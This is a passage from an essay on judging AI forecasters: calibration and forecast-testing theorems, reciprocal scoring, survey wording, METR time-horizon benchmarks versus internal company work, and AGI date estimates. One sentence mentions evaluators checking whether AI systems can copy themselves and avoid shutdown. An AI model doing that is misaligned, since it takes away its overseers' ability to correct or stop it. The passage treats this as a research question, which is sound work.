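After one success, a forecaster is about as likely to be lucky as skilled. After two, luck is an unlikely explanation, although by then eight of the 21 skilled people have failed at least once. These odds also depend on how common skill is among forecasters, which is itself a base rate. If only one forecaster in 100 were skilled, someone who succeeded twice would still have only around a 72% chance of being skilled.

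Skill at forecasting world events tends to last, as the superforecasters' results suggested and Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021) also report in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*. The paper *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* presents a one-hour test that explains 75% of the variance in forecasters' accuracy across a wide variety of events. The test may be a quick way to find promising forecasters, but it predicts accuracy on questions in general, so a high score doesn't show that someone will beat a trend line on AI.

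Repetition works only if the second period is a fresh test. If AI progress stays fast for two years, the same optimists will pass twice. Optimists will also tend to pass or fail together, so the number of lucky winners will be far from 21. If half of the 421 are optimists, around 200 people could pass in a fast year and almost none in a slow one. Success in 2026 by the people who ranked highly in 2025 would be most convincing on questions where progress was slower than the trend, or where one subject sped up and another didn't.

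### What someone who knows nothing can pass

Even with unlimited data, a test of forecasting skill can fail to detect that a forecaster is ignorant. Economists have studied this problem by imagining a forecaster who has no idea what will happen but knows how she will be tested and wants only to pass.

Calibration is the easiest test to pass without skill, since anyone who always states the base rate passes it. In *Calibration*, Foster and Vohra (2011) describe their 1998 proof that a weather forecaster can make herself calibrated in the long run whatever the weather does, even if an opponent who knows her method chooses the weather.

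One way for a forecaster to make her stated chances of rain match how often it rains is to keep a tally of the outcomes after each permitted forecast, say 0%, 10%, 20% and so on. At 0%, rain can't have come less often than she said, and at 100% it can't have come more often. So there must be two neighbouring forecasts, perhaps 40% and 50%, where rain has come too often after the lower one and too seldom after the higher one. She chooses between these two at random, with suitable odds. If she chose the higher forecast, rain improves its tally, and if she chose the lower one, a dry day does. She has to choose at random because an opponent who knew exactly what she was about to say could always make it wrong.

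Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, extended the result from calibration to any test that ends after a fixed period and almost never fails someone who knows the true probabilities. In a one-day test, any forecast might be the true probability, so a test that almost never fails people who know the truth has to pass nearly everyone. For longer tests, the proof treats forecasting as a game against an opponent who chooses the true probabilities. If the forecaster knew which probabilities the opponent was using, she could announce them and pass. The minimax theorem, a basic result about two-player games, then implies that she has a random strategy that passes just as reliably without knowing them. Keeping the test secret doesn't help, because she can treat a secret test as a random choice among known tests.

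The theorems are less damaging to AI forecasting than they sound. The tally method works by correcting past errors, so a forecaster using it must see each result before making the next forecast. Someone who publishes all her forecasts for the year in January can't use it until the following January. The strategies can also require an infeasible amount of computation. Fortnow and Vohra (2009), in *The Complexity of Forecast Testing*, devised a quick test in which the data encode a large number followed by its factors, and a forecaster fails if she gives the correct factors a low probability. To pass without already knowing the factors, she would have to factor large numbers, which people believe is too hard for any ordinary computer.

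Another option is to relax the fairness condition. Stewart, an economist at the University of Toronto, shows that effective tests are generally possible if the tester starts with some beliefs about how the world works and accepts a small chance of failing a real expert. A test against a baseline also breaks the condition, because a perfect forecaster will fail if the baseline happens to give the true probabilities. But an ignorant forecaster can't reliably beat the baseline by any strategy, because under a proper scoring rule no forecast has a better expected score than the true probabilities. Foster and Vohra similarly suggest that fund managers can show they are informed by outperforming a benchmark, without knowing the truth about the market.

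A judge can verify even more by comparing rival forecasters. *Comparative Testing of Experts* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2008) considers two forecasters, one of whom knows the true probabilities. The judge multiplies together the probabilities that each forecaster gave to what actually happened and picks the one with the larger product. Suppose that events with a true chance of 70% happen 70 times out of 100. A forecaster who said 70% each time would have a product about 3,700 times that of one who said 50%. Al-Najjar and Weinstein prove that, for any desired level of confidence, a fixed number of forecasts is enough to identify the informed forecaster, unless the other's probabilities are nearly always close to the truth.

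Feinberg and Stewart (2008), in *Testing Multiple Forecasters*, test two experts on the occasions when they disagree. If one repeatedly gives a 40% chance that unemployment will rise while the other gives 30%, unemployment can't rise in both 40% and 30% of those periods, so at least one expert must fail. An expert who knows the truth always passes this test. An ignorant expert fails unless the truth falls in a set of possibilities that is small in a technical sense.

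These guarantees are strongest when one of the rivals knows the probabilities, and nobody forecasting AI does. Feinberg and Stewart point out that several ignorant experts can together manipulate Al-Najjar and Weinstein's test. If the ignorant experts don't coordinate, a stricter version of Feinberg and Stewart's own test usually fails all but one of them, but it also fails some real experts. The winners of an AI forecasting contest between superforecasters and domain experts could still be worse than a trend line, so the organisers should enter the trend line as a contestant.

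### Questions that nobody can settle soon

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes a way to score long-range forecasts without waiting for the outcomes. The method divides people with strong forecasting records into two separate groups and asks each person to predict the other group's median forecast. Closer predictions earn better scores, and everyone can have a score within days.

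The hope is that forecasters can best predict what careful forecasters will say by working out the answer carefully themselves. Karger and colleagues illustrate this with Anna, Bob and Charlie, who must predict how many people pandemics will kill in the next century and who win a prize only if they agree. They could win by all saying zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the serious modelling, they have to do it too in order to match her answer.

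This can go wrong in several ways. Participants may expect the other group to be biased and copy the bias. They may be lazy, or collude with a friend in the other group. They may also know something the others don't, and using it would lower their score. Karger and colleagues respond that such private information is rare in large teams. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding a piece of information, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.5%. But one person's discovery hardly moves the median of 50 forecasts unless that person persuades the others.

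To test whether the method reduces accuracy, researchers asked 1,284 online participants in June 2021 to forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, including COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices. One randomly chosen group could win $100 for accuracy under the Brier score, another could win it for being closest to the forecasts of a superforecaster panel, and a control group had no reward for accuracy.

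| Group | Error of median forecasts | Error across the whole range of forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| No reward for accuracy | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Reciprocal scoring | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Brier score | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| 17 superforecasters | −0.87 | −0.82 |

The figures are the typical participant's error in standard deviations from the control group's average, so lower is better. Predicting the superforecasters worked as well as predicting the facts on the main measure, but slightly but significantly worse on the second measure, which also used people's forecasts of the extremes.

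This is good evidence that reciprocal scoring makes people try harder, but weak evidence that it would help with AGI dates, since all ten quantities were less than a month away and anyone could look up their recent values. The mathematical case for the method also assumes that each forecaster's evidence is right on average. In spring 2026, the LEAP panel's experts and superforecasters gave almost the same median forecast for time horizons. Under reciprocal scoring, each median would have earned a nearly perfect score for predicting the other, yet both now look far too low. Eric Schmidt would have scored very badly in 2025 for expecting AI to solve a major mathematical problem soon.

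Reciprocal scoring rates forecasters on how well they predict another team's forecasts. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) call it a silver standard, to use alongside the gold standard of real outcomes, and warn that agreement between teams may reflect shared misconceptions. They propose attaching a reciprocal question to every long-range one. They expect accuracy on reciprocal questions to decline more slowly than accuracy on ordinary ones as the forecast horizon lengthens, but add that nobody knows how fast either will decline.

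### When the wording spoils the question

Asking people to predict other people's opinions can also cause confusion about what they are predicting. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute gave LEAP members descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. Its report said the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario. But the survey had asked what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened.

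Forecasting the share of a panel that will say progress was rapid is different from forecasting whether it will be rapid. Someone who is certain that progress won't be rapid but expects 23% of the panel to say it was should answer 23%. Another forecaster might give rapid progress a 20% chance, and expect 90% of the panel to choose it if it happens and 10% if it doesn't. Under a squared-error score, her best answer is the average, 0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × 10 = 26%. Under an absolute-error score, her best answer is 10%, even though her probability of rapid progress is still 20%.

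After readers noticed the problem, the institute corrected the report, which now says that the average expert expects 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario. The correction couldn't fix the answers, because at least one member said he had misread the question, and nobody knows how many others did. The scenarios were also a problem. Even the slow one had robots loading dishwashers in some homes by 2030, so anyone who expected less still had to pick it as the closest match.

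The institute had a reasonable motive for asking about the panel's vote, which can be counted and used to score answers. Nobody can objectively settle which of three stories the world most resembles. A better survey would ask for each member's own probability, which would go unscored, as well as a prediction of the panel's vote. It would also help to test the wording on a few people first and ask them what they thought the question meant.

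### Nearer questions about distant events

Instead of predicting opinions, forecasters can use Tetlock's method of linking long-range questions to early signs. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock want signs that are closely related to the long-range outcome but not to one another, so that each adds something new. They also propose a way to compare candidate signs before any resolve. Forecasters give the probability of the long-range outcome twice, once if the early sign appears and once if it doesn't. The evidence ratio is the gap between the two average answers divided by how much forecasters disagree within each case.

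In their illustration, the early sign is AI scoring above 70% on a programming benchmark by 2030, and the distant event is world economic growth above 15% a year by 2045. Forecasters might give that growth a 45% chance if AI passes 70% and a 10% chance if it doesn't. If their answers had a standard deviation of 15 points in the first case and 5 in the second, the evidence ratio would be the 35-point gap divided by the average standard deviation of 10, or 3.5. If the early sign were instead the Red Sox winning the World Series, forecasters would give the same answer in both cases and the ratio would be zero. A high ratio shows only that forecasters agree the sign matters. If they all share a mistaken theory of how AI affects growth, the ratio will be high even though the question is useless.

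Good early signs of whether a long-range AI forecast is right have proved hard to find. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a 2023 project in which 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, mostly superforecasters, spent eight weeks looking for questions that would resolve by 2030 and change their minds about the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100. The worried group's median probability started at 25% and the sceptics' at 0.1%. One of the best questions they found was whether METR or a similar group would discover dangerous abilities in an AI system, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Participants expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

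That disagreement was about catastrophe, not about when powerful AI would arrive. Both groups thought it very likely to arrive by 2100. Early signs may well be more informative about dates, but correlated questions are a problem here too. Rosenberg and colleagues point out that an AI system that seeks power is also more likely to be able to write and deploy other AI systems, and they don't know how strongly their questions are related. Ten early signs that would each close 5% of the gap alone might together close little more than 5%.

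## From one-year accuracy to confidence about AGI dates

Nobody can yet score a forecast of when AGI will arrive, so readers tend to judge the forecaster by earlier predictions whose outcomes are known. That makes sense only if skill at predicting next year's benchmark scores also helps with predicting a date that may be decades away, and there is little direct evidence that it does.

### Short-range records and long-range views

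Participants in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament made both short-term and long-term forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute later compared their accuracy on the 38 resolved questions with their estimates of several catastrophic risks by 2100. All the correlations were close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Knowing who had been more accurate so far would not have helped someone decide whether to side with the participants who feared AI or with those who didn't.

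This doesn't prove that short-range skill is useless over longer periods, because nobody knows yet which long-range forecasts are right. The test was also fairly weak. With only 38 questions, luck probably explains much of the difference between participants' scores. If lasting skill accounted for a fifth of the variation in scores, a true correlation of 0.3 between skill and views on risk would show up as about 0.13 (0.3 × √0.2). With 169 participants, a correlation below about 0.15 is hard to tell from zero.

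More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%. If he has, the result will favour the experts by nine to one, but if he hasn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only 99 to 91, which is hardly any evidence.

The AI Digest's survey for 2025 is more relevant to AGI dates because it asked respondents when they expected high-level machine intelligence, meaning unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Epoch AI found that, on the five benchmarks, respondents who expected it by 2030 had a mean score of −0.014, while those who expected it later had a mean of 0.059. Higher scores are better, and individual scores ran from about −6 to 2. A gap at least that large would appear by chance 39% of the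 time (p = 0.39).

The results didn't consistently favor either people who expected human-level AI by 2030 or those who expected it later. The first group tended to forecast higher benchmark scores, but progress beat the median forecast on some benchmarks and fell short of it on SWE-bench Verified. The survey also couldn't test the forecasts of people who expect AGI late in the century, since 90% of its respondents expected high-level machine intelligence by 2040.

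Political forecasts provide some evidence about much longer periods. In 2023, Tetlock and colleagues published an analysis of forecasts that experts had made in 1988 and 1997 about the next 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists were better than generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but no better at predicting which borders would change. Accuracy also fell faster as forecasts looked further ahead on subjects where specialists had no short-range advantage. This mildly supports trusting long-range forecasts from people with a good short-range record on the same subject. However, AI changes quickly, and Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose things that change slowly.

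### The step from benchmarks to AGI

A forecaster who uses a benchmark to date AGI has to predict how fast the score will rise and decide what score would amount to AGI. A one-year forecasting record tests only the prediction. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize who has argued that AGI is decades away. They differ crucially in how closely they think benchmarks track progress towards human-level AI. They could forecast every score equally well for years without settling that disagreement.

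In spring 2025, AI could do about half of the hour-long tasks on METR's graph. Ho (2025), in *Where's my ten minute AGI?*, asked why it hadn't automated more work, since billions of people still write emails, most of which take less than an hour. *Interpreting the METR time horizons post* similarly argues that few jobs involve planning more than a month ahead, so an AI that could do anything a person can do remotely in a month could automate much of the economy. But METR's tasks covered only technical work and reasoning.

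METR has described several ways in which its tasks are easier than real work. They are well defined, and they don't require knowledge that an employee would have built up, such as familiarity with a company's code. Training adds to the problem, because any task that a computer can grade can also be used for reinforcement learning, and companies train heavily on such tasks. To avoid exaggerating what models can do, METR would have to build more realistic tasks than the companies do, which it considers hard.

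METR's original paper rated its tasks for messiness, meaning features that make real work difficult. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* argues that METR should have led with the messier half, on which no model succeeded more than 30% of the time. Those models are now old, and METR found no sign that progress on the messier tasks was slower. The November 2026 update still found a weakness in judgement. According to Newsroom America, models failed to design useful tests and did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

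The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel says that models are becoming more impressive at the rate people with short timelines predict, but more useful at the rate people with long timelines predict. Epoch AI largely agrees, but considers AI companies' unexpectedly fast revenue growth a possible exception. Revenue is relevant because customers presumably pay for usefulness rather than benchmark scores.

### Work inside AI companies

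AI companies can compare benchmarks with their own work. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had built an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Those longer tasks seem close to the 27 hours that METR measured, but the system relies heavily on human direction. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that agents needed human intervention in more than half of their successes on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

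In November, OpenAI published a second report on how agents were speeding up its research. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports the company's finding that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model). Success depended heavily on the type of work, so no single task length describes what the agents can do.

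Ramez Naam based his case against extrapolated time horizons on data like these. The gaps already described, 33-fold for OpenAI and 41-fold for Google, compare benchmark scores with internal work for the same models. When Naam instead used the best model available on 1 September, the ratios rose to 133 and 177. He also found that between June and October, task lengths inside OpenAI grew much more slowly than either the METR trend or *AI 2027* implied. He calls many of the forecasters' predictions "stunningly accurate" but argues that they forecast the wrong thing.

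Naam lists three objections from critics. One is that the Epoch Capabilities Index may be a poor basis for the comparison, since he used it to infer time horizons that METR hadn't measured. But a gap remains without the index. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 46% of tasks lasting two to four hours, while the longest task length at which METR has recorded a 50% success rate is 27 hours, roughly ten times as long. The two figures come from different models and tasks, so this is only a rough check.

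Another objection is that some of the companies' tasks may be impossible. Suppose an AI succeeds at 50% of 25-hour tasks, 80% of five-hour tasks and 94% of one-hour tasks. If 15% of a company's tasks are impossible, perhaps because the underlying idea doesn't work, the AI's success rate on one-hour tasks falls to 0.85 × 94% = 80%. Its 80% time horizon drops from five hours to one, while its 50% time horizon drops only from 25 hours to about 17. Impossible tasks could explain why the gap looks so much wider at 80%. But they could explain the whole tenfold gap at 50% only if they made up nearly half of OpenAI's tasks.

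The third objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the companies Naam studied. He had little data on Anthropic because the company hasn't published the same detail. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal evidence, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders can't tell whether the objection is right.

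The companies' figures could also understate the progress between June and October, because employees choose which tasks to give an agent and give it harder ones as it improves. Even so, the gap between benchmarks and work appears to be real, though nobody has precisely determined its size.

### How much the gap delays AGI

A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so it would close in 20 months if the length of tasks AI can do at work doubled every four months, as on the fast METR trend. Errors in METR's measurements matter even less, since the 2.3-fold shift that ErnestScribbler found possible equals only about five months of progress at that rate.

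A difference in growth rate matters much more. The next table shows when AI would succeed at 80% of tasks that take a skilled person a year (2,000 hours). Its projections start in November 2026 at either the nine hours inferred from benchmarks or the 16 minutes measured inside OpenAI. A year-long task is an arbitrary stand-in for AGI, and the 12-month doubling time is only an example of slower progress.

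| Starting point | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 hours (benchmarks) | 2029 | 2031 | 2034 |
| 16 minutes (work at OpenAI) | 2031 | 2034 | 2039 |

Someone who starts from benchmarks and trusts the fast trend gets a date ten years earlier than someone who starts from OpenAI's work and expects a doubling every year. Forecasts of METR's results don't test how quickly AI is improving at real work, so they can't show which of the two is right. Naam's evidence of slower growth covers about four months at one company, too short a period to establish a trend. A few more years of such data would be better evidence about AGI dates than another year of accurate benchmark forecasts.

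### How often the ranges were right

A forecaster who can't predict an AGI date accurately could still give a range that reflects their uncertainty. The AI Digest's survey let respondents add ranges they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer, and Epoch AI counted how many of those ranges contained it.

| Question | Ranges given | Share containing the answer |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 146 | 87.0% |
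| RE-Bench | 149 | 86.6% |
| OSWorld | 127 | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath | 132 | 76.5% |
| Cybench | 130 | 70.0% |
| Public concern | 111 | 73.0% |
| Revenue | 111 | 57.7% |

On the benchmarks, people's ranges contained the outcome 81% of the time on average, close to the intended 80%. The finance chiefs' stock market ranges did so only 36% of the time. The revenue ranges, however, would have needed to be about 1.6 times as wide to reach 80%, by the same bell-curve calculation applied to the finance chiefs. Much of the problem was that people expected too little growth, so a higher forecast would also have helped.

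These results are encouraging but rest on little evidence. The 146 ranges for SWE-bench Verified were all forecasts of the same number, so one surprising model could have made most of them wrong at once. The seven questions produced only seven outcomes, and not all of them were independent. Giving a range was also optional. On each question, fewer than 40% of the people who answered gave a valid range, and those who did may have been more careful than the rest.

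Ranges for AGI dates are harder to get right than ranges for benchmark scores. Respondents knew the current score on each benchmark, and most scores couldn't go above 100%. A range for AGI has to allow for unknown growth over many years and for doubt about what level of ability counts as AGI. AGI will also arrive at most once, so no forecaster can build up a record of how often their AGI ranges are right.

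### How far apart the dates are

People who give a date for AGI may have different events in mind. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists several, including AI taking over AI research, AI affecting the physical world, and the point when people can no longer change course. These events could be years apart, or almost simultaneous if, once AI can do research, it quickly builds something much better.

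Lifland and colleagues forecast both a Superhuman AI Researcher, which could replace a company's human researchers, and "Top-Expert-Dominating AI", which could automate all white-collar work. The second is their name for AGI in the strict sense of beating top human experts. Both forecasts assume no large deliberate slowdown.

The LEAP panel defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile employee on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as human labour. The Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely it was that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists, and, if so, in which year they would agree.

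| Who | What they forecast | When |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027 |
| Mowshowitz | Superhuman AI Researcher | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | 35% to 65% before 2028 |
| LEAP superforecasters | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | Median of 2047, if it happens before 2100 |
| LEAP experts | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | Median of 2050, if it happens before 2100 |

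Different definitions can't explain the whole spread. The panel's dates are about two decades later than those of Lifland and colleagues, even though its bar was in some ways lower, because matching the 90th percentile is easier than beating top experts. This may be partly because the panel answered by May, before AI solved a famous mathematical problem and before METR's report on Anthropic. A majority of the panel could also take years to agree that AGI had arrived.

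The panel's medians also make AGI look closer than its members believe. The experts' median date of 2050 assumes that the panel will agree before 2100, and the median expert gave that only an 80% chance. The overall chance of agreement by 2050 is therefore about 40%. Interpolating between 2050 and the experts' 75th percentile of 2065, the overall chance reaches 50% around 2057, when the conditional chance is 62.5%. This is approximate, because the medians of separate questions don't combine exactly.

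The panel also forecast when AI would reach 80% success at tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The median forecast was 2030 for experts, 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public. If Naam is right to infer nine hours from benchmark scores, AI has already reached this level. An expert who had expected this in 2030 and AGI in 2050 could keep the 20-year gap, which would move AGI to 2046. Or the expert could reason that a step expected to take about four years had taken half a year, and shrink the gap by the same factor of eight, which would move AGI to 2029. The early result is consistent with both, so the choice depends on how closely the expert thinks benchmarks and AGI are linked.

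### How far to move towards a forecaster

Suppose a baseline gives AGI a 10% chance within ten years, and a forecaster with a good short record gives it 80%. A reader doesn't have to accept either number. If w is the chance that her forecasts are right and the baseline is wrong, a sensible estimate is:

Estimate = w × her probability + (1 − w) × the baseline's probability

The reader starts with a guess at how common real skill is, say one forecaster in five, or odds of 1 to 4. Each result then multiplies those odds by the probability that she gave to what happened, divided by the probability that the baseline gave to it. If she said 70% on each of six independent questions where the baseline said 50%, and five of the events happened, the ratio is:

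(0.7 ÷ 0.5)⁵ × (0.3 ÷ 0.5) ≈ 3.2

Odds of 1 to 4 become 3.2 to 4, so the chance that she is skilled is now 45%. If that skill applied fully to AGI dates, the estimate would be 0.45 × 80% + 0.55 × 10%, or about 41%. Someone who thought only one forecaster in 20 was skilled would, after the same record, put the chance of skill at 15% and the estimate at 20%.

But skill at one-year questions may not carry over to AGI. In the last column of the table, the reader gives it a one-in-three chance of carrying over, so w is a third of the chance that she is skilled. The one-in-three figure is a guess, because nobody has measured it.

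| Her record | Chance she is skilled | Estimate if skill carries over | Estimate if it has one chance in three |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 24% | 15% |
| Five out of six, but worth only one independent question | 23% | 26% | 15% |
| Five out of six, all independent | 45% | 41% | 20% |
| 25 out of 30, all independent | 99% | 79% | 33% |

If the overall pace of AI progress determined all six results, the second row applies, and her record hardly changes the estimate. In the last row, the reader is nearly certain that she is skilled at one-year questions, but the estimate stops at 33% because that skill may not carry over to AGI dates. More one-year successes can't raise it further, but accurate forecasts several years ahead or better evidence about how benchmarks relate to work could.

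The choice of baseline can matter more than the forecaster's track record. Laplace's rule gave a 40% chance of AGI within ten years when it counted only the years since 2012. If the reader used 40% as the baseline instead of 10%, the estimate after six independent questions would rise from 20% to 46%, even with the same doubt about whether the forecaster's skill carries over. The formula also assumes that either the forecaster or the baseline is right, when both could be wrong.

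A reader can combine several forecasters by giving each a weight and assigning the remaining weight to the baseline. With 15% weight on someone who says 80%, 15% on someone who says 20% and 70% on the 10% baseline, the estimate is 22%. The weights have to be applied to probabilities rather than dates. If one forecaster expects AGI between 2027 and 2029 and another expects it between 2050 and 2065, averaging their medians gives about 2043, which is outside both ranges.
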